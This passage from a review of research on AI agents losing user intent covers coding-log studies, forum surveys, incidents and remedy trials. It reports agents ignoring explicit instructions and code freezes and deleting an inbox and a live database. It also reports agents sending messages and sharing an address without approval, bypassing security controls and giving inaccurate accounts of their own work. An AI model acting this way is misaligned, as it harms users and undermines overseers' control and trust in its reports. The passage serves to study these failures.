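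The finding that most requests are loosely specified would probably hold even if many of the labels were wrong. The division of blame between user and model might change, because even careful readers could disagree about whether "the NK" was a vague request or a careless guess.

### Pushback against coding agents

Baumann and colleagues measured pushback in sessions that programmers had chosen to publish. The programmers had installed Entire, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents alongside the code. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects, three times as many sessions as in April.

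Users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent while it was working in 4.5%. The interruption rate is close to the 5% Anthropic found among newcomers to Claude Code. Agents stopped to ask the user a question in about 3% of turns.

The researchers distinguish three types of pushback that come after the agent has finished:

- A *correction* supplies missing information or redirects the work. In one session, the user pointed out that the agent had overlooked a data field it could have used.
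- A *rejection* refuses or reverses the work. One user undid changes that the agent had already saved and asked for a completely different approach.
- A *failure report* tells the agent that something doesn't work. One agent announced a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken.

Only some of this pushback is evidence of lost intent. A user may report a failure when the agent understood the request but wrote bad code. The correction category also includes cases where the agent did what the user originally wanted and the user then changed their mind. Pushback therefore measures how much steering agents need, but it overstates how often they misunderstand.

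The 45.7% is also uncertain because a small model assigned the labels. The model agreed with human judges on whether a message contained any pushback in 79 of 100 cases, and on the type of pushback in 67. If it mislabeled the same share of the whole collection, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25%, if every error was a false alarm, to about 67%, if every error was a missed objection. The errors probably go both ways, which would put the true rate closer to 45.7%.

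Claude Code has a planning mode, in which the agent works out what to do before it changes anything. Leaving this mode made up 0.1% of all the agents' tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Users seem to read the plan, see that it isn't what they meant and stop the agent while the mistake is still easy to fix. In one session, the user asked for an update to a project's introductory file, and the agent began installing software instead. The user interrupted and sent the same request again, word for word.

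Users object more often than agents ask questions, which suggests that agents should ask more, though questions can't prevent objections to bugs that neither side knows about until someone runs the code. The count of questions may also be too low, because it appears to cover only a built-in tool for asking the user and would miss questions typed at the end of an ordinary reply. Agents asked more often when the user wanted code written (6.8% of turns) than when the user wanted code explained or tested (2.7%), which is sensible, since a wrong guess does more harm when the agent is going to build on it.

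### How much of the agent's code users keep

Programmers commit finished work, which saves it to the project's permanent history. Baumann and colleagues traced each line that an agent wrote to see whether it was committed. In the April data, 44.3% of the lines were committed. Users deleted 42.2%, agents overwrote 9.3%, and users rewrote the rest.

Programmers also delete experiments and temporary code that did their job, so a deleted line doesn't necessarily indicate a misunderstanding. Most of the deleted code had not just been moved elsewhere. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, and in 92 of them the code didn't reappear in the commit in any form.

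By September, the share of lines that survived had risen to 59.4%. Better agents may explain much of this, but the collection had changed too. Claude Code's share of the sessions had fallen from 85% to 69%, and the number of projects had more than tripled. Sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code had grown from under 20% in February to over 50%. In the April data, users kept 59% of the agent's lines in those sessions and 38% when they wrote part of the code themselves. The survival rate can't show whether people who leave all the writing to an agent get code that suits them better or check it less.

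### What goes wrong in coding sessions

Tang and colleagues examined what each objection was about. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. The first SWE-chat release supplied 5,785 of the sessions, and the rest came from SpecStory, another tool that saves conversations with agents. About 60% of the sessions took place in code editors such as Cursor. The others took place on the command line, where users type to an agent in a text window and tend to hand over larger jobs. More than two-thirds of the command-line sessions came from SWE-chat, so the two studies don't provide independent evidence about those sessions.

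GPT-5.4 read each session and listed the episodes in which the agent departed from what the user had asked for or meant, and the user objected. It then reviewed the list and removed 46% of the entries, often because the agent might have done the work somewhere the log didn't show. Two people checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% genuine.

The model then gave each episode one or more *symptom* labels, which describe what went wrong.

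| Symptom | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violated a constraint | 38.33% | The user wanted to approve tasks before the agent marked them as done, and the agent marked them anyway |
| Misread the user's intent | 26.95% | The user asked for a list split into pages, and the agent made it scroll endlessly |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | The agent declared all ten parts of a task complete, and the user then ran into a database error |
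| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | The agent wrote a test that expected the year 1961 where the program gives 1936 |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | The agent blamed old settings for errors that came from the project's own files |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | The user asked why one slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format of the presentation |
| Issued a malformed command | 2.87% | The agent joined two commands with a symbol that the user's system didn't accept |

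The slide example shows how an agent can exceed its authorisation in undramatic ways. The user asked a question, and the agent treated it as permission to edit. It also guessed wrong about what the user wanted, which was to have the whole presentation in landscape.

The sessions give a rough idea of how common overstepping is in ordinary work. The 10.20% amounts to about 1,640 episodes, or 8 per 100 sessions. Some sessions contain several episodes, so at most 8% of sessions had an overstep of this kind that the user objected to. That is less than half the rate in AuthorizationBench, where every task contained a temptation to overstep. The real figure could be higher than 8%, because users don't notice every overstep, and some of the violated constraints also concerned what the agent was allowed to do.

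Tang and colleagues found far fewer problems per turn than Baumann and colleagues, although they used many of the same sessions. Tang and colleagues found 0.13 episodes per turn in editors and 0.05 on the command line, while Baumann and colleagues found pushback in nearly half of all turns. These rates differ by up to a factor of nine, probably mainly because the two studies counted different things. Tang and colleagues could count five complaints about one mistake as a single episode, and they didn't count users who merely changed their minds. They also preferred missing an episode to including a doubtful one.

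### Clear instructions that agents did not follow

A separate set of labels gives the likely *cause* of each episode. Most of the examples below are episodes from the previous table.

| Cause | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow a clear instruction | 36.49% | An agent's change wiped a product's user accounts, and its next change would have done so again |
| Cannot determine | 26.85% | The agent reported a finished task that didn't work, and the log doesn't reveal why |
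| Underspecified instruction | 15.36% | The user didn't explain how people should move between pages of the list |
| Acted too soon | 11.11% | The agent wrote the test for the year without understanding how the program worked |
| Expanded the task | 9.47% | The agent took the question about the slide as a request to change it |
| Lost earlier context | 4.30% | The agent deleted something that the user had asked it to keep |
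| Followed its own defaults | 2.44% | The agent added extra checks to a script that the user wanted kept minimal |

Episodes in which the agent failed to follow clear instructions outnumber those involving underspecified instructions by more than two to one, and those involving lost context by more than eight to one. Users are commonly advised to write better prompts, but in the first group they had already said what they wanted. A longer first message wouldn't necessarily have helped, and might have given the agent more instructions that it could fail to follow.

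However, "did not follow a clear instruction" is a leftover category. GPT-5.4 used it when the instruction was clear and no more specific cause fitted, so the label hardly explains why the agent failed. Some of these agents may have lost the instruction when their software compacted (shortened) the conversation. This would be hard for GPT-5.4 to detect, because it read the user's messages in full but only the beginning and end of each long reply. In very long sessions, it saw just 500 characters of a reply. The 4.30% for lost context is therefore probably too low, and it is least informative for the long sessions where compaction matters most.

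The deleted accounts also show how loosely the model could apply the label. The user wanted to let people log in without a password. According to the description of the episode, once the first loss became visible, the agent should have inferred that it must preserve the accounts. The user had angrily made this clear by the second attempt, but had not stated it at the start.

Human judges also found causes hard to assign. Two researchers chose the same cause labels for 65% of a sample of 100 episodes, and the model matched their agreed answers 72% of the time. For symptoms, the figures were 79% and 84%. Random mistakes wouldn't explain a gap as wide as the one between 36% and 15%, but a consistent bias toward blaming the agent could.

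Shao and colleagues attributed 61% of the friction in chats to vague requests, which seems to conflict with the 15.36% here. Part of the difference may be real, because programmers often have exact requirements and put them in writing. The methods also differ, since a chat can count as having friction even if the user never complains, whereas a coding episode counts only if the user objects. Users may just add the missing detail when their own request was unclear, and they are more likely to object when an agent breaks an explicit rule. Both percentages could therefore be right for what each study measured, but neither would apply to delegated work in general.

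Even within programming, failures differ by setting. Violated constraints appeared in 49% of command-line episodes and 32% of editor episodes, while underspecified instructions caused 11% on the command line and 18% in editors. Command-line sessions are longer, so the agent has to follow a rule for more turns. But the two settings also involve different agents and tasks, and the logs don't show how much each of these factors contributes.

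### What the breakdowns cost

In 90.50% of episodes, the user lost time or trust but the agent did no lasting damage. In another 8.44%, the agent caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken program. In 11 episodes, or 0.07%, the damage was hard to undo. In most of these, the agent had crossed an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do. In one episode, the agent published a release without confirmation, and in another it rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

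These rates are low, but they come from sessions in which someone was watching closely enough to object. Tang and colleagues also note this and doubt that this oversight will last as agents work for longer in the background. On the command line, damage more often reached beyond the code, for instance to a live website.

In the study, a resolution can be seen in the log for 1,504 episodes, or 9.33% of the total. Of these, 91.49% were resolved only after the user pushed back, 5.52% by the user taking over, and 2.99% by the agent correcting itself. The outcome of the other 90.67% of episodes is unknown, because a user whose problem has gone away usually just moves on to the next request.

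The low rate of self-correction is also largely a result of the study's design. The study counts an episode only if the user objects, so it misses mistakes that an agent notices and fixes before the user comments. The rate therefore doesn't measure how often agents catch their own errors.

Misreadings also tended to cluster across sessions. After a session with at least one episode, the next session on the same project had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. A demanding user, a difficult project or an unfixed fault could produce this pattern.

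### Fewer breakdowns, but more of them broken rules

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the fitted number of episodes per turn fell by about 0.12, or 12 fewer episodes in every 100 turns. Some of this decline may come from the growing share of command-line sessions, which had a lower rate per turn to begin with. Tang and colleagues checked their trends separately for editors and the command line, but they report those results for the mix of symptoms, not the overall rate.

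Violated constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of episodes, while faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach made up a shrinking one. The rise in violated constraints holds in both settings. The share of inaccurate self-reports also rose in both, but neither increase is statistically significant, so this trend is less certain.

Constraint violations can make up a growing share of episodes even as agents commit fewer of them. If episodes fell from 20 to 10 per 100 turns while the share that violated constraints rose from 30% to 45%, violations would fall from 6 to 4.5 per 100 turns. Agents in this example have improved at respecting what the user told them, but more slowly than at everything else.

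Tang and colleagues suggest that training is responsible. Developers can automatically test whether code runs and reward a model when it does, but they can't as easily test whether the agent followed a user's particular conditions or described its work honestly. Consistent with this, they found that violated constraints and faulty code appear in the same session less often than chance would predict. Writing correct code and respecting a user's rules seem to be partly separate skills, so a model can improve at one without improving at the other. Users might also have started giving agents more rules as they trusted them with bigger jobs, which would increase the share of violations even if the agents hadn't changed.

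### What never reaches the log

None of these records contains the user's intent, so the labelling model has to infer it from what the user typed, and usually from a later complaint. A vague request that the agent interpreted correctly looks like any other successful request. The studies of coding sessions can therefore show how many breakdowns began with a vague instruction, but not how likely a vague instruction is to cause one. Estimating that likelihood would also require counting the vague requests that turned out well.

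Programmers also fix small mistakes in the code themselves without mentioning them to the agent. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that programmers are more likely to complain about a broken rule or an unwanted change, which probably inflates the share of violated constraints. The most complete failures can be missing from the logs. If a user gives up on an agent's work and never commits it, Entire doesn't publish the session, so SWE-chat makes agents look more successful than they are. In the Claude.ai study, if someone closes the window and starts a new chat, the log shows a short conversation followed by another, which can hide the failure.

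The people in the coding studies aren't typical either. They work in public and agreed to share their sessions, and about 16% of the SWE-chat sessions come from the project that makes the recording tool. Companies' private code may be harder for an agent to understand, and company employees may be less patient.

Users also can't object to a mistake they haven't noticed. A log of the restaurant conversation would end with a confirmed booking and perhaps a thank-you. If four people then arrived on Friday and found a table for two, the log would still show a success unless one of them went back to the conversation to complain.

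## What users report, and what single incidents show

Someone whose agent booked a table for the wrong number of people may complain online, even if they never return to the conversation. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities, three centred on programming and five on AI agents more broadly. They found that 4,367 of the posts described a failure in delegated work.

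The researchers counted only problems with the agent's conduct, such as claiming to have edited a file it never touched, and excluded outages and programming problems the agent couldn't solve. They drafted a list of failures from 120 posts, used GPT-5.1 to search for kinds they had missed, and ended up with 23 categories in seven groups. GPT-5.1 then labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures, with some posts describing more than one.

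### Complaints about intent and authority

The largest group, 29.0% of the failures, involves when agents stop and what resources they use. For instance, an agent may run for hours without progress. The table shows the categories most directly related to what the user wanted or permitted.

| What the agent did | Failures | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
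| Departed from the expected or agreed procedure | 763 | 11.5% |
| Widened the task unasked | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a serious step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Made a plan that didn't fit the request | 117 | 1.8% |
| Bypassed a safety or security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |
| Acted outside its assigned role | 52 | 0.8% |
| Gave other agents unapproved work or access | 42 | 0.6% |

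In one of the role violations, a user wanted only recommendations, and the agent began rewriting the text.

Users complain about agents acting without asking more than three times as often as they complain about needless questions. This suggests that agents err towards acting, at least in programming. But coding agents ask so few questions that they have little opportunity to ask needless ones, and an agent that asked more often would presumably annoy more people.

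### Why forum counts are not rates

The percentages in the table are shares of the failures people posted about, so the 7.5% for widening the task is not the share of all jobs in which agents do this. Nobody knows how many jobs those people delegated without trouble. The 4,367 posts about failures make up 2.7% of the 163,487 posts, but this isn't a failure rate, because the other posts include tutorials, product news and general opinions. GPT-5.1 also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample, because the researchers kept only the labels it was confident about.

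People also choose what to post about. To see how much this matters, Mittal and colleagues gave each of 73 experienced agent users descriptions and short scenarios for five of the categories, and asked whether anything similar had happened to them. Of 17 people asked, 15 had seen an agent give in to the user's view against the evidence, and 13 of 16 had seen one flatter them or apologise too much. These two categories made up only 1.4% and 1.3% of the failures reported on Reddit. Across all 23 categories, the Reddit ranking was unrelated to how many participants had experienced each failure (a correlation of 0.03).

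The participants' memories were no better a guide. Before reading any scenarios, they described a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 recalled a specific failure in delegated work, and none mentioned flattery.

The scenario study gives a better idea of which failures are familiar to users, but it doesn't give a rate per task either, because it counts anyone who had ever experienced a failure, whether once or every day. Only 14 to 17 people judged each category, so if eight out of 16 had experienced a particular failure, the true share among similar users could be from about 28% to 72%.

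Trends on Reddit are also hard to interpret. Failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of the total over the 18 months, while violated constraints took up a growing share in Tang and colleagues' coding sessions. The two results needn't conflict, because complaints about wasted time and money grew on Reddit, which lowers the share of everything else, and Tang and colleagues had no category for them.

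### Serious failures that are hard to notice

The participants also rated each failure from 1 to 5 for how serious it was and how easy it was to notice. They generally rated the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the categories). Bypassing a security control averaged 4.2 for severity, and asking needless questions averaged 1.9. Acting without asking was among the failures they rated both serious and hard to notice.

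Part of this pattern may come from participants imagining failures they had never experienced. Nearly half the ratings (178 of 365) came from people with no experience of the failure in question, and they tended to rate failures as more serious and harder to notice. A category that few participants had experienced would therefore look worse on both scales. This can't explain the whole pattern, because experience shifted the severity ratings by less than a point, while the categories differed by up to 2.4 points.

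The least noticeable failures are probably more common than the participants' answers suggest. If an agent quietly switches off a security check and the job gets done, its user will sincerely say that this has never happened to them.

A failure can create extra work for users even when they rate it as minor. One participant threw away an agent's unrequested changes and redid the repair by hand, but called the failure only slightly serious and was willing to delegate again. That participant now checks the agent's changes directly instead of relying on its summary.

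### Regret after a successful task

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, use the term *delegation regret* for what people feel when an agent does the job competently but takes a step they wouldn't have approved. They had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can handle files, send messages and run commands. The documents were invented, and the emails went to a test account.

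In one task, OpenClaw wrote and sent an email to a professor. Afterwards, the 20 students rated their trust in it at 3.1 out of 5 and their wish to be asked first at 4.65, while no other task scored above 2.85 on the second measure. When the researchers asked what was most confusing or risky, all 20 mentioned that OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them. They were much more relaxed when it identified the final version of an assignment for them to hand in. A mistake there could have hurt their grade, but they could check the file before submitting it.

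The email is not a clear example of overreach, though, because the task was to draft and send it. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a review. The agent was authorised to send the email, but the student's intent included a condition that the instruction left out. The email task also had the lowest success rating, 3.7 compared with at least 4.3 for the other tasks, so some of the unease may have been about the email's content.

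In a clearer example, OpenClaw drew up a two-day schedule. The students rated the result 4.3 for success, but eight of them were surprised that it had also saved a file to their folder. The study shows that people can be surprised by what an agent does even when the result is good. It is weaker evidence of how strongly or how often they react this way, because all the students did the tasks in the same order with one agent that didn't offer previews.

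### What an incident can establish

A documented incident proves that a failure is possible and, if the messages survive, can show the order in which things went wrong. A forum count can't show that order, and neither kind of evidence shows how common a failure is. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that by May 2026 the database of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, held 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. Without knowing how many tasks agents carried out over the same period, nobody can turn that count into a rate. Such cases are still useful material for experiments, and AuthorizationBench grew out of a similar collection.

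An incident is also more likely to become known if it happens to someone with an online audience, which most people whose agent deletes some emails don't have. The first three cases below happened to a safety researcher at Meta, the founder of an online community for software businesses, and a YouTuber who reviews gadgets. All three told an online audience what happened.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the agent OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had performed well for weeks on a test inbox, but when Yue connected it to her real one, it began deleting emails despite this instruction.

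Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshots. One of the agent's commands was to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue asked what it was doing and repeatedly tried to stop it from her phone. When that failed, she ran to the computer hosting the agent and shut down its processes.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the deletions to the loss of Yue's condition during context compaction. This is plausible, since Wang and colleagues produced the same failure with nearly the same instruction, but only the summary from Yue's own session could confirm it. If compaction was the cause, weeks of success on the test inbox were poor evidence of how the agent would handle the real one, because a small inbox may never fill the context.

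Compaction doesn't explain why Yue's later messages failed to stop the agent. The software may have held them back until a series of commands had finished, or the model may have read them and carried on. Reports of the damage also differ. TechBriefly says the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026), in Fortune, says it deleted the entire inbox. Users can usually restore emails from the trash, so the permanent loss may have been smaller than either account suggests.

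### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, spent nine days building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs the code. The agent deleted his live database even though he had called a code freeze, a temporary halt to all changes. He had also told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

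Lemkin had clearly told the agent about the code freeze, and it had ignored code freezes before. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* includes a post in which he described Replit as "constantly ignoring code freezes". His intent was therefore lost after he gave the instruction, but it is unclear whether the freeze was still in the agent's context when it deleted the data. The freeze was also only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete a live database.

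Lemkin then asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, according to Tom's Hardware. In its replies, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and had made a "catastrophic failure of judgment" (SFist, 2025).

This confession is weak evidence of what went wrong. A model writes an explanation from the text in its context, which needn't contain the real cause, and an apology for panicking is what a person might write in that position. Lemkin's question was also leading, and models tend to agree too readily. At least one of the agent's other statements, that Lemkin couldn't recover the data, was wrong. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback feature that covers databases. Replit did recover the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

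### The keyboard sale

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's personal agent, Muse, handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. He entered his address as the pickup point. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian, describes what happened next:

1. A buyer called Usman asks whether a keyboard is still available, and Muse replies at once that it is.
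2. Muse agrees a price with him and sends him Robb's address.
3. Usman arrives with his wife and daughter and writes that he is there. Muse replies, "yep I'm here!"
4. Nobody comes out, and Usman leaves after 20 minutes. An hour later Muse sends him an apology in Robb's name, with the excuse that Robb "got tied up".

Robb knew nothing about the sale at the time. He later found that he had chosen "always allow" when Muse asked for permission to message buyers. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* reports that the message template contained his pickup address. In the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Robb explained that he had expected Muse to check with him before it accepted an offer or shared the address. He thought he was approving routine messages, but the permission also covered messages that could close a sale. His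 intent was therefore probably lost at the permission prompt, before any buyer had written.

Meta said it had found no breach of Robb's privacy settings, and promised to make the prompt clearer. The permission may explain why Muse sent the address, but not why it told Usman that Robb was at home. Muse also apparently suggested that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum for another item, and Meta acknowledged the error. Robb told Muse to stop giving out his address and had friends test whether it had stopped. According to Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, Muse gave the address to five more people.

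When Robb asked Muse what had happened, it replied that it had wrongly combined two permissions, one to use the address for pickups and one to reply automatically. This explanation is more credible than the one Replit's agent gave because it fits the settings that Robb and Meta found in the records. But it doesn't establish how the model reached its decision. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* notes that Robb's screenshots don't show why Muse released the address or treated the pickup as approved, and that only a log or an explanation from Meta could settle this.

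People had downloaded Muse 3 million times by the time of the Guardian's report. That doesn't make the risk one in 3 million, because a seller whose agent accepts a low offer has little reason to contact a newspaper. (Usman, at least, bore no grudge. He later came back and bought something else from Robb.)

### A speaking slot at Davos

An agent can also commit its user to a cost they never agreed to. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* recounts a case from the New York Times in which Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a start-up in San Francisco, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured a slot for $30,000, which he couldn't afford.

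Andrew Lee, the founder of Tasklet, which supplied the agent, told CBS that such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict. That would put some of the blame on Heyneman, but CBS doesn't quote the rest of his instructions or report whether he had to pay. The $30,000 bill alone doesn't show what went wrong. If he never mentioned money, the agent followed an underspecified instruction and missed a condition that most people would take for granted. If he had set a budget, the agent ignored a clear limit.

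## Trials of remedies

Asking the user questions is the most obvious way to avoid losing their intent. The agent that won Sebastian Heyneman a $30,000 speaking slot, for example, could have asked him for a budget first. Researchers have also tried remedies that need nothing from the user, such as repeating earlier messages or having a second model write down what the user currently wants.

### Repeating the request

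Laban and colleagues tested two kinds of repetition in their piece-by-piece conversations. In *recap*, the conversation runs as usual, and then a final message restates every piece of the request. In *snowball*, each user message repeats all the earlier pieces and adds the next one. The table gives average scores on the four kinds of task whose answers can be marked right or wrong.

| How the request arrived | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
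|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Piece by piece | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Snowball | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| Recap | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Recap recovered about half of what the models had lost, though some of this may come from the extra attempt that the added message allows. Snowball recovered 18% of GPT-4o's loss and 31% of GPT-4o-mini's. (The paper gives a range of 15% to 20%, which fits only GPT-4o.)

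Laban and colleagues consider recap unrealistic because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. That objection is fair for a chat, but an agent's software can detect when the agent is about to send an email or pay a deposit, and could restate the user's conditions at that point.

Tack and colleagues tested repetition on a newer model, GPT 5.5, with a user who changes the request. In one version, every turn includes a reminder to review the conversation carefully before answering. In the other, called *oracle recap*, every turn restates the user's current task and all the conditions revealed so far. This summary comes from the experiment's records, so it is always correct. On database queries where the user switched tasks twice, GPT 5.5 scored 65% without help, 75% with the oracle recap, and 80% when it got the final request in a single message. The reminder also helped, but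 less than the recap.

### Why a correct summary still leaves a gap

An oracle recap tells the model what the user wants, so if working that out were the only difficulty, the model should do as well as it does with a single message. It still scores five points lower, but that is only five questions out of 100 and could be chance. In IntentFlux, Zhang and colleagues found a much wider gap. After the user had changed their mind several times, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 0.549 out of 1 even with an exact list of the final requirements, compared with 0.778 from a single message.

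The likely reason is that both remedies add a correct summary without removing the requests the user has withdrawn or the replies based on them. Even with a clear statement that the user now wants a count of customers, a model can still reuse most of the query it wrote to list them.

The gap doesn't appear everywhere. In simulated delivery, shopping and travel services, Qwen3.5-122B fully completed 31% of tasks when given the exact list and 19% when given the whole request from the start. Perhaps a list that arrives late in a long task is harder to overlook than a request at the beginning.

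If old text in the conversation causes the problem, removing it should help more than adding new text. A user can remove it by opening a new chat and writing everything they now want in one message. The model then also loses any useful work in the old conversation, although a coding agent can usually read its earlier work from the files.

### Rewriting the conversation as one request

Liu and colleagues automate this in four steps:

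1. The researchers take five tasks of each kind and pair a failed conversation with the single message that got the same task right.
2. A language model compares the pairs and writes a short list of rules for rewriting, such as ignoring the assistant's guesses.
3. In a new conversation, another model, the *mediator*, follows these rules and turns everything said so far into one request, written as if by the user.
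4. The assistant answers that request in place of the conversation.

A mediator might combine the four restaurant messages into "Book a table for four people at a vegan restaurant in Brooklyn." The table shows the method's results on Laban and colleagues' tasks.

| Model | Full request | Piece by piece | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
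| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered more than half the loss for every model. Scores rose most on calls to other software, by 40 to 46 points, and least on arithmetic, by 8 to 13. The published average of 92.7 for GPT-5.2 is probably an error, since its four task scores average 91.1.

Other ways of condensing the conversation did much less for GPT-4o-mini. A plain summary raised its average from 53.6 to 54.7 and made its database queries worse. Mem0, a system that stores facts about the user and retrieves them later, raised the average to 56.5. This fits Liu and colleagues' view that models fail to apply facts they already have.

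GPT-4o-mini's scores in the two studies also support the idea that old text in the conversation hurts performance. The model scored 84 with all the pieces in a fresh message, 74 with the mediator's imperfect rewrite, and 67 when a perfect restatement came at the end of the old conversation. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues revealed the pieces in a more logical order, but the model seems to do better with a slightly wrong request in a fresh context than with an exact one that follows the old conversation.

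### What a rewriter can add

The made-up rewrite of the restaurant request settles two points the user left open: whether "four" meant people, and whether the whole menu had to be vegan. The assistant can't spot either guess because it never sees the original messages, just as an executor can't check an orchestrator's brief against the user's request. The user may not see the rewrite either, because Liu and colleagues intend the mediator to work without interrupting the conversation.

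Rewriting poses a further problem for an agent because the rewrite is in the user's voice. If the mediator infers that the user would accept a deposit and writes "pay a deposit if necessary", the agent reads this as permission from the user. Showing the user the rewritten request before any action that is hard to undo would catch many such errors, but would give the user one more thing to read.

Some of the rules may also suit the benchmark better than they suit real users. Liu and colleagues give the example of a rule to assume that users aren't satisfied with an answer unless they explicitly approve it. This is always true in their test, because a conversation continues only if the last answer was wrong. But a real user who asks about parking without commenting on a recommended restaurant may be happy with the recommendation.

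### Keeping a list of current requirements

StateForge, which Zhang and colleagues built to accompany IntentFlux, keeps the conversation and adds a running list to it. After each user message, a model called the tracker adds, deletes or replaces items on the list, and deletes conclusions that depended on a deleted item. If the user gives up on Manhattan, for example, the tracker also deletes a note that the party should take a particular subway line. The list separates what the user stated from what the tracker inferred, which the mediator's rewrite doesn't do.

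The software places the updated list just before the user's latest message. A final check compares the answer with any format the user asked for and can have the model try again. The table shows Qwen3.5-122B's average score with each kind of help.

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation, condensed by a rolling summary | 0.354 |
| The conversation, condensed by compaction | 0.392 |
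| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and an exact list | 0.549 |
| The final request in a single message | 0.778 |

StateForge recovered about a quarter of the loss, and the share of tasks that earned full marks rose from 26% to 37%. The summaries helped little, probably because a summary can keep both the old value and the new one without making clear which applies.

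StateForge's whole gain might come from extra computing and a reminder near the end of the context, rather than from the list itself. In a second run, Zhang and colleagues compared StateForge with two simpler recaps that used as many model calls and as much text. StateForge scored 0.428 and the recaps scored 0.403 and 0.441, differences too small to distinguish from chance on 125 tasks.

A bad list is worse than no list, since the model scored 0.156 when a tracker with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) kept the list, less than half its score with the conversation alone. A tracker with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion. Training raised the smallest tracker close to the largest one's level, so keeping the list doesn't require a large model.

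Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to update the list in its own reasoning, with no separate tracker. Its score in changing conversations rose from 0.296 to 0.461, but its score on single messages fell from 0.745 to 0.718.

### Why training on single replies rewards guessing

None of these remedies can supply a condition that the user never mentioned. The model has to ask for it, and the usual training does little to encourage this. In preference optimisation, people usually rate only one reply at a time, so a question looks unhelpful to them next to a finished piece of work, even if it would have led to better work two messages later.

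To change this, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply for the conversation it leads to. During training, a simulated user continues the conversation from each candidate reply, and the reward is the average score of those continuations:

reward(reply) = average of [task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interaction rating]

Task success measures how close the final result is to what the simulated user wanted. The second term penalises text that the user has to read and write, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. A language model supplies the interaction rating, from 0 to 1. The researchers found that looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between the benefit and the amount of computation.

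In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. An untrained model immediately writes one that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. The trained model first asks how to split the text and how to handle errors. A helpfulness judge prefers the first reply because it looks complete. Both replies score zero on a test of immediate correctness, since the first is wrong and the second contains no code. Only the score that accounts for later turns is clearly higher for the question.

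In simulated conversations, the trained model outperformed the better of two untrained versions by 5% on documents, 18% on programs and 32% on mathematics. These relative gains look large because the starting point was low. In mathematics, the trained model solved 16.5% of problems, up from 12.5%, which is eight more out of 200.

### People working with a model that asks

Wu and colleagues also ran a study with people, which few of these trials have done. They had 201 online workers write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of fiction with one of three assistants: an untrained Llama 3.1 8B, the same model with an instruction to ask questions, or the trained version. The workers didn't know which assistant they had.

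Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the untrained one, and people finished 10.4% faster. About 57% of people using the trained model gave their document one of the top marks, compared with 39% of those using the untrained one. Ratings of the untrained model fell as the conversation went on, while ratings of the trained one rose.

Telling the model to ask questions worked less well than training it. People took longer with the prompted version than with either of the others, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over." One user of the trained model also had to repeat information they had already given.

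The study is encouraging, but it doesn't cover delegation. Participants had to exchange at least eight messages, which suits an assistant trained for conversation. A wrong guess about a blog post also takes only a revision to fix. Llama 3.1 8B is an old and very small model, and a stronger one might have needed less training for the same benefit.

The training may have mostly made the model ask for clarification more often, without making it much better at distinguishing ambiguous questions from clear ones. On a separate set of questions, the rate at which it asked roughly tripled for both kinds, from 16% to 53% of ambiguous cases and from 10% to 28% of clear ones.

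### Asking about missing details in software tasks

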